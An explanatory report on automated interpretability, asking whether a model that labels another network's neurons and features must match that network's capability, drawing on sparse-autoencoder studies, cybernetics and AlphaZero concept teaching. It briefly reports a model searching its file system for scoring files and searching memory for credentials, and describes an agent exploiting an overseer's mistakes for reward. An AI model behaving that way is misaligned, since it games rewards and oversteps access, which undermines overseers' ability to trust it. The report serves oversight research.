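# Whether explaining a neural network requires an explainer at least as capable as the network

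## What it means to explain part of a neural network

Automated interpretability is the use of language models to write plain-language descriptions of the parts of other neural networks. A language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers set during training, and nobody can tell why the model did something by looking at them. Researchers therefore divide the network into small parts, record what makes each part active, and have a second language model describe the pattern. People wrote these descriptions at first, but there are too many parts. GPT-2 XL, a small model from 2019, has 307,200 neurons. In November 2026 the public catalogue Neuronpedia announced 8.6 million neurons from nine models, and 1.3 million explanations, on its blog, *The Residual Stream*.

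Developers already use such labels to monitor their own models. Anthropic's researchers monitored the internal parts of Claude Mythos Preview during training, according to the system card (a report on a model's testing) published in April 2026. In one episode the model searched its file system for files related to the scoring of its task. A part that the researchers had matched to "strategic manipulation" became active during the search, so the monitoring software flagged the episode for review. This kind of monitoring works only if the label is right. Anthropic also trained an earlier version of Mythos Preview to summarize the activity inside the newer one. The earlier version is probably close to its successor in ability, but it may share the successor's faults. If Anthropic instead used an older, weaker model that it had better reason to trust, could that model correctly describe the parts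 of the stronger one, or must an explainer be at least as capable as the network it explains?

The target network is the network being studied, which some papers call the subject model. The explainer is the model or person that writes the descriptions.

### Neurons, features and sparse autoencoders

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer represents each token as a list of numbers. A neuron is one position in that list, and its activation is the number at that position for a given token. Researchers also use "activation" for the whole list.

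Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, even though neurons seem like the natural parts of a network to describe. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages that web browsers send to servers) and Korean text. No explainer, however capable, could give a short description that fits this neuron.

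A common explanation for this is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more kinds of content than it has neurons by giving each kind a direction, a particular pattern of activity across many neurons. These directions are called features. They overlap, but they seldom interfere with each other because few features are active on any one token.

To recover the features, researchers train a second, much simpler network, a sparse autoencoder, on the target network's activations. It approximates a layer's activation list x as

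x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where b is a constant, each d is a fixed direction and each f is the activation of that feature on the current token. Training penalises the error in the approximation and also the total size of the f values, and the second penalty pushes most of them to zero. Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons, and worked mainly with a set of 4,096 features. One of them then rated neurons and features without knowing which was which. For the typical neuron he could not even form a guess about what it represented, while for the typical feature he had a confident and specific one.

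Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons can serve as building blocks just as sparse as the features of an autoencoder. In this report, "component" means any part of a network that one can describe on its own, including both neurons and features.

### Describe, simulate, score

Most current work builds on a procedure that Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) developed at OpenAI. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, they had GPT-4 describe every neuron in GPT-2 XL. Besides the target network and the explainer, the procedure needs a third model, the simulator, which reads a description and predicts the component's activations on text. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) applied the procedure to features as follows.

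1. They ran the target network on fragments of 64 tokens from 50,000 lines of web text, recorded the feature's activation on every token, and rescaled the activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
2. They took the 20 fragments with the strongest activations, gave five of them to GPT-4 along with the activations, and asked it to suggest when the feature is active. The answer is the description.
3. They gave the description to GPT-3.5, the simulator, and had it predict the activation on each token of ten other fragments. Five of these were strongly activating and five were random.
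4. They computed the correlation between the predicted and the real activations. This is the explanation score.

The simulator must have no access to the real activations. Then, if its predictions are good, the information can only have come through the description.

The usual measure is the Pearson correlation. With a for the real activations, p for the predicted ones, and ā and p̄ for their averages, it is

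r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²]

A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the real activations, 0 means no relation, and a negative score means that they tend to move in opposite directions. Take a feature that is active on two words of the sentence "She left Paris for Lyon today", and two candidate descriptions of it:

| | She | left | Paris | for | Lyon | today | Score |
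|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activations | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 6 | 0 | |
| Predicted from "the word Paris" | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.76 |
| Predicted from "French cities" | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0.99 |

For "the word Paris", the numerator is 56.7 and the denominator is √(67.3 × 83.3), or 74.9, which gives 0.76. For "French cities", the numerator is 74.7 and the denominator is 75.8, which gives 0.985.

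The first description misses Lyon and still gets 0.76, because one strong match and four correct zeros outweigh the miss. The second predicts 8 for Lyon where the real value is 6, and its score barely drops. A third description, "place names", would lead to the same predictions as "French cities" on this sentence and so get the same score. Only a text that mentions Berlin or Cairo could separate them. This is a weakness of the method. In 2024 the research group EleutherAI gave the example of a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" is far too broad, but a simulator that marked every "stop" could still reach a high correlation, since simulation scoring rarely tests the cases where the feature is inactive.

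Scores on real components are mostly much lower than in the Paris example. Among the first five features that Cunningham and colleagues list from one layer, "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, "legal terms and court case references" 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" −0.11. OpenAI reported descriptions scoring at least 0.8 for just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons in its GPT-2 work. Average scores rose with the explainer's ability and were poor for larger target networks. A low score could mean that the explainer missed the pattern, that the simulator misapplied a good description, or that the component, like the citations-and-Korean neuron, has no short description, and the score alone doesn't show which.

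Researchers have since mostly changed the details of this method. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, gave the explainer 40 short examples from across the range of activation strengths, because descriptions written from the strongest examples alone tended to miss the weaker ones. They put the cost of describing a million features at $200. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), two open models, Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral-Small-24B, each write descriptions and test the other's on new text.

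### What a component responds to and what it causes

A good explanation score means that the description predicts when the component is active. The score doesn't measure how the component then affects the network's output. OpenAI's summary gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. Such a neuron might raise the chance that the next word starts with a capital letter, or it might keep count of sentences. Its activations and description would be the same either way.

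The text that activates a feature can also be about a different subject from the output it promotes. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, found a feature that is active mainly on text about business competition and that, when amplified, pushes the output towards war. The feature promotes phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither observation would have shown alone. Across four language models, descriptions based on activating text were generally worse at capturing a feature's effect than descriptions based on output, and combining the two kinds did best overall.

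To learn what a component causes, researchers need to intervene by changing an input or an internal activation and observing what changes in the network. When Cunningham and colleagues removed a feature that was active on apostrophes, the main effect was a lower predicted probability of "s" as the next token, as one would expect from words like "let's". In Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic researchers amplified a feature labeled "unsafe and risky code" during an episode where the model had been searching a computer's memory for access credentials. The model searched less and often refused to continue, although the label might suggest that it would become more reckless. The researchers suspect that the feature also carries a negative connotation, which triggers a refusal at high strength.

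Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested OpenAI's descriptions of GPT-2 neurons in two ways. They checked whether a neuron was active on all and only the text that fitted its description, and whether it carried the described concept's influence on the output. Even the most confident descriptions had high error rates and little or no causal effect. Some newer pipelines separate the two tasks from the start. *ADAG* (2026) uses one prompt to identify the text that activates a neuron and another to identify the continuations it contributes to.

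How capable an explainer must be may depend on whether it describes a feature by its inputs or by its effect on the output. Paulo and colleagues point out that describing a feature by its inputs means approximating all the computation that leads up to it, which could be hard if the target network is highly capable and the task is difficult. The same feature's effect on the output might still be simple enough for a less capable explainer to spot. One of their features had no simple description in terms of inputs, but when active it made the model produce words related to reputation.

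Understanding the whole network is a much larger task than either, because it would require explaining how components combine across layers to produce what the network does. OpenAI's procedure does not attempt this. Even for a single layer, it is hard to measure how much has been explained. When Bricken and colleagues replaced their 512-neuron layer with its autoencoder's approximation, they kept 79% of the layer's contribution to predicting text. But they measured this using the features' exact numerical activations, not the English descriptions. A fairer test would run the network on activations predicted from the descriptions alone. Bricken and colleagues estimated that this would cost $12,500 to $25,000 at 2023 prices for 100,000 features on one text of about 4,000 tokens.

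### What "capable" can mean for an explainer

People usually call one model stronger than another when it has greater general ability, meaning it performs better across a wide range of tasks. The capability gap is the difference in general ability between the explainer and the target network. But general ability is only loosely related to whether a model can describe a given feature.

Sometimes an explainer fails because it lacks knowledge of the subject matter. Bricken and colleagues found three features for base64, a scheme that writes any data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. One feature responded mostly to the letters and another mostly to the digits. At first they could see no rule for the third. Their clue was the string ICAgICAg, which is base64 for six spaces. They decoded the other examples and found that this feature responds to base64 strings that encode ordinary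 text. To an explainer that had never learned base64, all three features would look like responses to gibberish, even if it scored well on law or medicine exams.

Skill at describing components is distinct from general ability and can change without it. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as explainers of GPT-2 XL neurons. OpenAI's original prompt listed every token next to its activation, which made the text hard to follow. With that prompt, GPT-3.5's descriptions of random neurons scored 0.096 on average and GPT-4's scored 0.121. Lee and colleagues then tried a plainer prompt that kept the text intact and listed the strongly activating words after it. GPT-3.5's average rose to 0.125, while GPT-4's barely changed, at 0.124. All these scores are low, and the two models described different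 numbers of neurons, so the comparison is rough. But giving GPT-3.5 a better prompt improved the scores about as much as replacing it with a much stronger model. If "at least as capable" refers to skill at describing components, a small model with the right prompt or training might qualify despite being worse than the target network at nearly everything else.

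## The argument that the explainer must match the network

The case for an explainer at least as capable as the target network has three premises and a conclusion:

1. To describe a component correctly, an explainer must be able to form the concept that the component stands for.
2. A more capable network contains components whose concepts a weaker explainer cannot form.
3. A weaker explainer has no other route to a correct description of those components.

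Therefore, to describe every component correctly, the explainer must be at least as capable as the target network.

Anthropic's base64 features illustrate premise 1, since an explainer that had never learned base64 could not have described them. Premise 2 extends the problem from missing knowledge to missing ability. A future network might predict chemical reactions better than any chemist, partly because one of its features responds to a regularity that no chemist has noticed. A weaker explainer, shown a list of reactions, might label the feature "organic chemistry", which is true of every example but much too broad.

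The argument needs premise 3 because people who lack a concept can often acquire it, as the Anthropic researchers did by decoding the base64 strings. A weaker explainer might also work out a concept by experiment, or learn it from text the target network produces. Premise 3 rules out every such route, including those nobody has tried, so it is the hardest premise to establish.

Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion applies only to describing every component. A developer who wants to know whether a model is deceiving its users needs only a small share of those descriptions, and people already have the concept of deception. A weaker explainer might fail to explain the chemistry feature but still find the features for deception. It would be less useful against a harmful plan that depended on the chemistry.

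Tests of whether a model can describe a pattern that it has no word for bear on premise 1, and comparisons of small and large target networks under the same explainer bear on premise 2. OpenAI's poor scores for larger targets fit premise 2, but they would also fit if larger networks simply have more components like the citations-and-Korean neuron, which no explainer could describe briefly. The result from Lee and colleagues, that GPT-3.5 with a good prompt matched GPT-4, is consistent with the argument because both explainers are far more capable than the target, GPT-2 XL. Evidence on premise 3 comes from work on whether a weaker model can check a description that it could not have written, what interventions reveal, whether a model can explain itself, and whether weak supervisors can train a strong explainer.

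### Three views of how the requirement grows

Suppose, as a simplification, that one number could measure general ability. Let T be the target network's ability and E(T) the least ability that an explainer needs to describe the target's components. The views differ on how E(T) depends on T. On the fixed-threshold view, E(T) is a constant, so an explainer above it suffices for any target. On the rising-threshold view, E(T) grows with T but may stay below it. On the parity view, E(T) is at least T.

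The table holds the explainer's ability at 50 while the target's ability grows. For illustration, the fixed threshold is 30 and the rising threshold is half the target's ability.

| Target's ability | Fixed threshold | Rising threshold | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | needs 30, succeeds | needs 20, succeeds | needs 40, succeeds |
| 80 | needs 30, succeeds | needs 40, succeeds | needs 80, fails |
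| 160 | needs 30, succeeds | needs 80, fails | needs 160, fails |

The failure would be gradual, since even a very capable network presumably has simple features, such as those for French cities and full stops, that a weaker explainer could explain. If the explainer must match the network, or if the capability it needs rises with the network's, the share of components it gets wrong should increase as the network becomes more capable relative to the explainer.

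The difference between parity and a rising threshold matters for safety. If an explainer needs only half the target's ability, developers could use a trusted model with ability 50 to explain one with ability 100. If those explanations gave them good reason to trust the second model, they could use it to explain one with ability 200, although errors might build up. Under parity, they could not begin this process, because the first model could not explain any model more capable than itself.

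An experiment to separate these views should vary both the explainer and the target, because if only the target varies, scores could fall for reasons unrelated to the explainer. If the explainer capability needed is fixed, scores should level off at the same explainer for every target. If it rises with the target's capability but stays below it, scores for a more capable target should level off at a stronger explainer, though still one weaker than the target. If the explainer must match the target, scores should not level off until the explainer is at least as capable as the target.

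### A dispute on LessWrong

The parity and fixed-threshold views both appeared in 2023 in the comments on a summary of OpenAI's neuron descriptions on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. One commenter wrote, "You need a larger model to interpret your model," and thought this did not look safe. The worry makes sense if the claim is true, because the larger model would need a still larger one to explain it.

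A sceptic replied that an explainer must be above some threshold of capability to be useful, but saw no obvious reason for the threshold to rise with the size of the network being explained. A larger network has more neurons to interpret, but each interpretation is not necessarily more complex, and the sceptic thought that anyone who claimed it was should have to argue for it.

The worried commenter thought the other side had the burden of proof. The commenter's intuition was that a smarter mind uses more sophisticated methods, which take proportionally more intelligence to analyse. The commenter compared this to arguing with a less practised debater, who hears "if A then B" as "A and B" or just "A", and who loses track of the overall reasoning by taking its parts in isolation. The sceptic answered that one can teach the listener the parts in order, starting with "not A", until "if A then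 B" is easy, and that a large network should likewise divide into manageable pieces.

Neither of them offered data, and both analogies are imperfect. The debater hears an argument once, at the speed of speech, whereas an explainer can record every activation and rerun the network repeatedly. The patient teacher in the sceptic's reply already understands the whole argument and knows where to divide it, but nobody understands a neural network that way.

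*Why I'm excited about meta-models for interpretability*, a LessWrong post, discusses training models to interpret the activations or parameters of other models. It suggests that building the explainer from a bigger model than the one it explains might improve results. This is a more practical form of the worried commenter's intuition, and a much weaker claim than that a smaller explainer must fail.

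### The saying about the brain

Another participant in the same thread brought up the saying that if the human brain were simple enough for us to understand, we would be too simple to understand it. O'Toole (2016), in *Modern Adage*, traced it to a 1977 book by George Edgin Pugh, who dated it to around 1938 and credited his father, Emerson M. Pugh, listed as a physicist in Today in Science History's *Emerson M. Pugh Quotes*. By 1980 some writers were crediting the biologist Lyall Watson instead.

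The saying depends on the assumption that the ability needed to understand a brain grows fast enough to always exceed the brain's own ability. In the notation above, E(T) must be greater than T for every T. Suppose instead that E(T) were 30 + T/2. A brain with an ability of 40 would need 50 to understand itself and would fail, but a brain with an ability of 100 would need only 80. The saying gives no reason to prefer the first assumption to the second, so it doesn't prove that no brain can understand itself.

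The participant who quoted the saying doubted it, and pointed to quines, which are programs that print their own source code. This is one in the programming language Python:

`s='s=%r;print(s%%s)';print(s%s)`

The text stored in `s` is both a template with a gap and the text that fills the gap. *From Idea to Reality* recounts how the mathematician John von Neumann used the same technique in his design for a self-reproducing machine. The machine interprets an encoded tape as instructions for building a duplicate, then copies the tape without interpreting it. Von Neumann also showed that such machines could produce offspring capable of more complex tasks than their parents.

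So a system can contain a complete description of itself and can build something that outperforms it. This removes one reason for believing the saying, but it gives little reason to think a weak explainer could succeed. A quine prints its own code without explaining what the code does. The equivalent for a neural network would be a printout of its billions of parameters, which interpretability researchers already have when they start.

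### Hayek's counting proof

In *The Sensory Order* (1952), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that any apparatus for classifying objects must be more complex than the objects it classifies. He took explanation to be a kind of classification, so he concluded that nothing can explain an object as complex as itself, and that the human brain can never fully explain its own operations.

In his proof, Hayek measured an object's complexity by the number of classes it falls under, and the apparatus's complexity by the number of different responses it must be able to give. If there are ten classes, each of which an object may or may not belong to, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible combinations. The apparatus needs 1,024 responses to tell them all apart, while any one object falls under at most ten classes. His simplest example is a machine that sorts objects by length. Each object has one length,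 but the machine must be able to respond differently to many lengths.

If this applied to language models, GPT-4 could not fully explain an exact copy of itself, and only something more complex could. But Hayek's measure of complexity has little to do with ability. By his count, a bathroom scale with 150 marks is more complex than the person standing on it, because a person has only one weight at a time. The proof requires a classifier to have enough distinct responses, and a language model has plenty. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁸⁰ possible strings of 20 words, far more than the number of components in any network. The hard part is choosing the right string, which the proof does not address.

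Hayek was also talking about full explanation, meaning a complete translation of mental events into physical ones. He thought that even a single mental process could not be fully explained, because its character depends on its relations to all the others. But he allowed an "explanation of the principle", which is what most people have of a clock when they know roughly how it drives its hands but could not predict exactly how fast it will run. A description such as "French cities" is closer to this kind of explanation than to the kind he ruled out.

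He also conceded that people who understood the principle by which the brain works might build a machine that fully reproduced the brain's action and predicted what it would do, even though no person could make the predictions unaided. He compared this to building a calculating machine that solves problems its builders have not solved.

A stronger result from computer science is that any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, given enough time and storage. A network with a trillion parameters, stored in two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. A laptop with a large enough disk, reading five gigabytes a second, could load every parameter in about seven minutes. If its processor kept up, it would produce the same text as a data centre, at roughly one token every seven minutes. Running the network this way would not explain it, but a weak explainer with access to the simulation could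 try any input and watch what happened. Premise 3 is true only if this would never be enough to explain the network.

### Ashby's law and the good regulator theorem

W. Ross Ashby was a British psychiatrist and a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Hayek's bibliography lists several of Ashby's papers, and Oliva's *The Road to Servomechanisms* traces the influence of cybernetics on Hayek's thought from *The Sensory Order* onwards. Ashby's best-known result is the law of requisite variety, from *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (Ashby, 1956). Variety is the number of distinct states something can take. The Cybernetics Society quotes his short version of the law, "only variety can destroy variety".

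Suppose a system faces D possible disturbances, a regulator has R possible responses, and under any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Then the regulator cannot reduce the number of possible outcomes below D/R. With 12 disturbances and 3 responses, at least 4 outcomes remain, and the regulator needs at least 12 responses to guarantee a single outcome. *Requisite variety and its implications for the control of complex systems* (Ashby, 1958) connected this result, the law of requisite variety, to Claude Shannon's theorem on how much noise a correction channel can remove.

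Ashby's law of requisite variety, like Hayek's proof, concerns the number of available responses, so it does not show that whatever oversees a complex system must be equally complex. Applied to explanation, the law would mean that an explainer needs at least as many possible descriptions as there are kinds of component to tell apart, and even a weak language model can produce that many.

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, seem to offer more, since an explainer certainly needs something like a model of what it explains. In their setup, the system's events S and the regulator's actions R together determine an outcome Z. Regulation is best when the outcomes vary least, which they measure by the entropy

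H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

where p(z) is the probability of outcome z. The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator's actions are a function of the system's events: for each event there is one action.

For the proof, suppose that an optimal regulator sometimes responded to the same event with two actions that led to different outcomes. Using one action more often and the other less could make the outcome probabilities more unequal, which would lower the entropy, so the regulator was not optimal. All the actions it uses for a given event must therefore lead to the same outcome, and it can keep one action for each event and discard the rest without changing the outcome.

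This is much weaker than the title suggests. Conant and Ashby noted that some equally successful regulators are not models, though they called these unnecessarily complex. The "model" can also be much simpler than the system. A thermostat that responds to thousands of possible temperatures with only "on" or "off" counts as a model because it always takes the same action at a given temperature. John Wentworth's 2021 post *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* adds that the proof lets the regulator see the system's state directly, so a regulator that passed its input through unchanged would count as a model of an arbitrarily complex system.

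Wentworth then worked out conditions under which a regulator must hold a model. The regulator has to make optimal decisions, store early information before the rest arrives, and have a reason to store no more than it needs. Later information must also be able to determine which of many tasks it faces. Under those conditions, what it stores must be equivalent to the probabilities of the system's possible states, given what it has seen so far. A similar point may hold for descriptions. A description meant for unforeseen later uses has to preserve whatever a future question might depend on, while one written only to flag deception can leave out nearly everything. But this concerns how much a description must contain, and a long, detailed description does not necessarily take a more capable writer.

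Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, replaced the 1970 theorem with one that covers every good regulator. They start with a set of acceptable joint states of an agent and its environment, such as those where a room is between 19 and 25 degrees. The agent is a good regulator if, from some starting states, the pair stays within that set forever. They proved that an observer can always interpret such an agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as sensory input arrives. The beliefs may be trivial, which is how the theorem covers simple robots that work with no apparent model. They treat the beliefs as part of the observer's interpretation, so another observer might attribute different ones to the same agent.

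In every version of the argument, regulating a system is a different task from describing it. A thermostat keeps a room warm without producing any description of it, and a seismologist can describe an earthquake in detail without being able to stop it. A proof about what control requires therefore does not apply to explanation without a further argument that the two need the same abilities, and none of these works gives one.

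### Informed oversight

The closest precedent in AI safety is the problem that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano called informed oversight. Arbital's *Informed oversight* describes a strong agent B that oversees a weaker agent A. A produces an output y, and B gives A a reward B(y). B wants A to serve B's real goals as well as it can, and y's value under those goals is U(y). This works if B(y) is an efficient estimate of U(y) relative to A, meaning that A cannot predict where B's estimate will be too high or too low. If A can predict B's mistakes, it can get more reward by exploiting them than by doing good work.

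According to Arbital, this can fail even when B is smarter than A. Christiano's original example was plagiarism in art. A judge may be a far better critic than the system that made a picture and still reward a copy as original, because the judge has never seen the source that the system copied.

This is a reason to doubt that general ability is what an explainer must match. An explainer more capable than the network could still miss what a component does if the component depends on an obscure fact the network picked up in training. Christiano later framed the goal as an overseer that knows every particular thing the agent knows, which is more demanding than being smarter overall. But a less capable overseer with the right access might do well. A judge with a log of every picture the system had looked at could catch the copy without being a skilled critic, because the judge already knows what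 copying is. An equally complete log for the chemistry feature would be a list of reactions, and the explainer would still have to see what they have in common.

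## Whether describing a feature requires having its concept

Premise 1 of the argument for a matching explainer is that nobody can describe a component correctly without being able to form its concept. But "having a concept" can mean several things. A person may recognise instances of the concept without being able to define it. Another may know only its role, meaning what tends to cause it and what follows from it. Someone with a full grasp can also reason with the concept and combine it with others. A person who lacks the concept may still be able to learn it.

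Suppose a scientist who sees only in shades of grey is studying a component that responds to red in an image-recognition network. Her computer stores each pixel as three numbers between 0 and 255, for red, green and blue light. By comparing these numbers with the component's activations, she finds that the component is active whenever the red value exceeds both of the others by at least 70. Her rule predicts every activation, so it gets an explanation score of 1, although she has never seen red. She can also use a light meter to sort new objects into red and not red.

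If she had only black-and-white prints instead of the numbers, a fire engine with pixel values of 200, 30 and 30 and a hedge with values of 30, 115 and 38 would appear as the same grey. She might write "fire engines, stop signs and some fruit", which would fit the prints she has but miss a red umbrella. She would be just as clever as before, but she would no longer have measurements that show the pattern.

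Her rule leaves out what red looks like, but no prediction about the component depends on that. It also leaves out why these cases belong together, which can affect predictions. People with normal colour vision see a tomato as red at noon and at dusk, even though the light reaching their eyes is different. If the component also adjusts for lighting, a rule she worked out from daylight photographs will fail at dusk. A colleague who sees colour would have expected the component to respond to the tomato at dusk, but she has to find out by measuring.

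She can also describe the component by its role. Suppose that when she raises its activation, the network labels more fruit as "ripe". She can report this without the concept of colour, but she needs the concept of ripeness.

### Knowing everything a Go program knows

In *Challenge: know everything that the best go bot knows about go*, the AI safety researcher Daniel Filan (2021) asked people to learn literally everything that the strongest available program knew about the board game Go. The best public program at the time was KataGo. Anyone who succeeded should be able to predict, without running the program, how it would answer an opponent who copied its moves. They should also be able to write a new program that played the same way, without copying the original's numbers.

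Filan chose Go partly because the programs plan ahead, so knowing which patterns activate which detectors would not be enough. The challenge would also require people to work out what it means for a network to know something. Filan thought the challenge would take at least ten person-years.

One reader asked whether anyone who met the challenge would have to play as well as the program. Filan imagined so, but added that the program's ability to do more computation complicates the question. Another commenter pointed out that anyone who can predict the program's moves is at least as good as the program. By that standard the parity view is true for Go, and no human explainer is close. According to *go lives*, an interview on the game designer Frank Lantz's newsletter, professionals who challenge FineArt online play with a two-stone handicap.

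In the same discussion, Paul Christiano suggested a "lazy" version of the goal, in which it would be enough to have a system that answers any question about what the program knows, or an object that contains all of it and that people can read a piece at a time, however large it is. For example, chess endgame tables list the result of every position with only a few pieces left. Each entry, such as "position X is a win for White", is easy to understand, though nobody could learn them all. The colour-blind scientist could make a complete and correct table of this kind without the concept of red, by listing her component's response to each of the 16,777,216 possible colours.

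A table like this is impossible for most of chess or Go because there are too many positions, so the knowledge has to be compressed. One commenter, Nisan, asked whether it could fit into a one-year training programme for professionals, and was fairly hopeful, since the course could leave out information that isn't really knowledge and build on concepts players already have. Another, interstice, doubted that the knowledge could be compressed. A program might judge a position by adding up 20,000 board features, each with its own weight, and the weights may have no pattern except that they predict winning.

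If interstice is right, the difficulty is mainly that the description is too long to be useful. The concepts are simple, since anyone who can add and multiply understands a weighted sum. A more capable explainer couldn't shorten the description, although it might be able to hold more of it in mind. Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, compared the challenge to turning an athlete's ingrained instincts into propositions. Filan was willing to accept propositions like "it's a good idea to do x in case y". Ngo replied that this came close to reviving the old style of AI, in which programmers wrote such rules by hand.

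### Whether one explanation can serve every learner

Jacob Pfau asked Filan whether the explanation had to work for any learner or could be fitted to a particular one, and suggested a measure R(m, l, e) of how good an explanation e of a model m is for a learner l. A learner-agnostic explanation is the single e with the highest average R over some group of learners, or the highest R for whichever learner it serves worst. A learner-specific explanation is the e with the highest R for one learner, so it may differ between learners.

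Suppose the colour-blind scientist and a painter with normal sight both want to know what the red detector does. The painter knows nothing about pixel values. The scores here are invented.

| Explanation | Painter | Scientist | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Responds to red" | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| "Red value exceeds the other two by 70" | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.65 |
| Each learner gets the better one | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.95 |

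Fitting the explanation to each learner can't make the average result worse, because one could always give both learners the same sentence. With two learners, a page with both learners' sentences would work about as well. But the page gets longer as the learners become more varied, and longer still if some of them need several steps to get from what they know to what the model does.

Pfau thought a learner-agnostic explanation was close to impossible for the Go challenge, and that explanations would need to be more learner-specific as models became more complex. He allowed that learner-agnostic methods might be enough for general questions, such as whether a model is pursuing an objective of its own. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, agree that the best explanation depends on the interpreter's starting concepts, and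 add that it also depends on the interpreter's purpose. Someone who needs a guarantee about a model's behaviour wants more precision than someone who wants to steer it roughly.

This complicates an idea the three views share, that an explainer needs some minimum level of ability. The painter may be no more capable than the scientist in general, yet each understands a sentence that is nearly useless to the other.

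### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

The most direct test of whether weaker minds can learn concepts from a superhuman network comes from chess. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself, but McGrath and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, could still predict many human chess concepts from its activations. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack.

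They defined a concept as a unit of knowledge that is useful for a task and leaves out irrelevant information. Someone who has grasped "beak", for example, can use it to identify beaks on birds. They assumed that a concept in AlphaZero is a direction in a layer's activations, much like a feature of a sparse autoencoder.

AlphaZero searches through possible continuations before it moves, and this search produces a preferred line of play and others that it rates lower. Schut and colleagues recorded the activations at each step of the preferred line, z⁺, and at the same step of a worse line, z⁻. They then looked for a direction v such that

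v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step

while keeping the total size of v's entries as small as possible, which makes most of them zero. The product v · z multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, so it measures how strongly a position shows the concept. Suppose a layer had only three numbers, and they were (2, 5, 1) in the preferred line and (4, 3, 1) in the worse one. The direction (0, 1, 0) would give 5 against 3 and meet the condition. When a plan works by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality runs the other way. To favour advanced ideas, they used positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move.

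Many of these directions would represent familiar ideas or apply to only one position, so the researchers filtered them. For each direction, they collected other positions that met the same conditions, which they call prototypes. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same best move as the final version less than 20% of the time, trained it on some of the prototypes, and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped much less. This test of teachability removed 97.6% of the directions.

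They then tested for novelty by approximating each direction from the main directions in AlphaZero's activations on its own games, and again from those on human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the closer match. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original ones.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the final test. Each worked on three or four concepts in three stages, with four puzzles per concept at each stage. They first solved puzzles unaided, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally solved new puzzles that used the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle belonged to. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

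| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

The overall success rate rose from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error (a measure of the uncertainty in that average) of 0.12, which looks too small. If they calculated it across the 13 concepts, it should be at least 0.3, given that average, that mix of rises and falls, and the fact that scores change by whole puzzles. The gain would still be unlikely to come from chance alone, but much less certain than the published figure suggests.

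Besides chance, the grandmasters might have improved because the new puzzles were easier, though the researchers split the puzzles at random. Seeing AlphaZero's solutions might also have prompted them to look for strange moves in general, without teaching them any particular concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and call the study a proof of concept. They could have tested it by showing some grandmasters random positions from AlphaZero's games in the study's middle stage, as they did with the earlier version of the program. Since each grandmaster studied different concepts, a failure could be due to the concept or the player.

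Even a small sample could show that some such concepts are teachable, because one clear case would be enough, but it can't show what share of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn. The grandmasters saw only concepts that had passed the teachability filter, which would have removed any real concept that was too hard for the earlier version of AlphaZero to learn, along with the useless ones. The study also doesn't show how skilled a learner must be. The researchers chose champions because they suspected that only experts at the frontier could learn these ideas.

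In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to the natural square, e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. This takes an extra move, but the pawn's advance exposes the black king enough for White to give up the queen later and still stand better. If the pawn had not advanced, White would be losing. The grandmaster solved none of four puzzles on this concept before the teaching and two of four after it.

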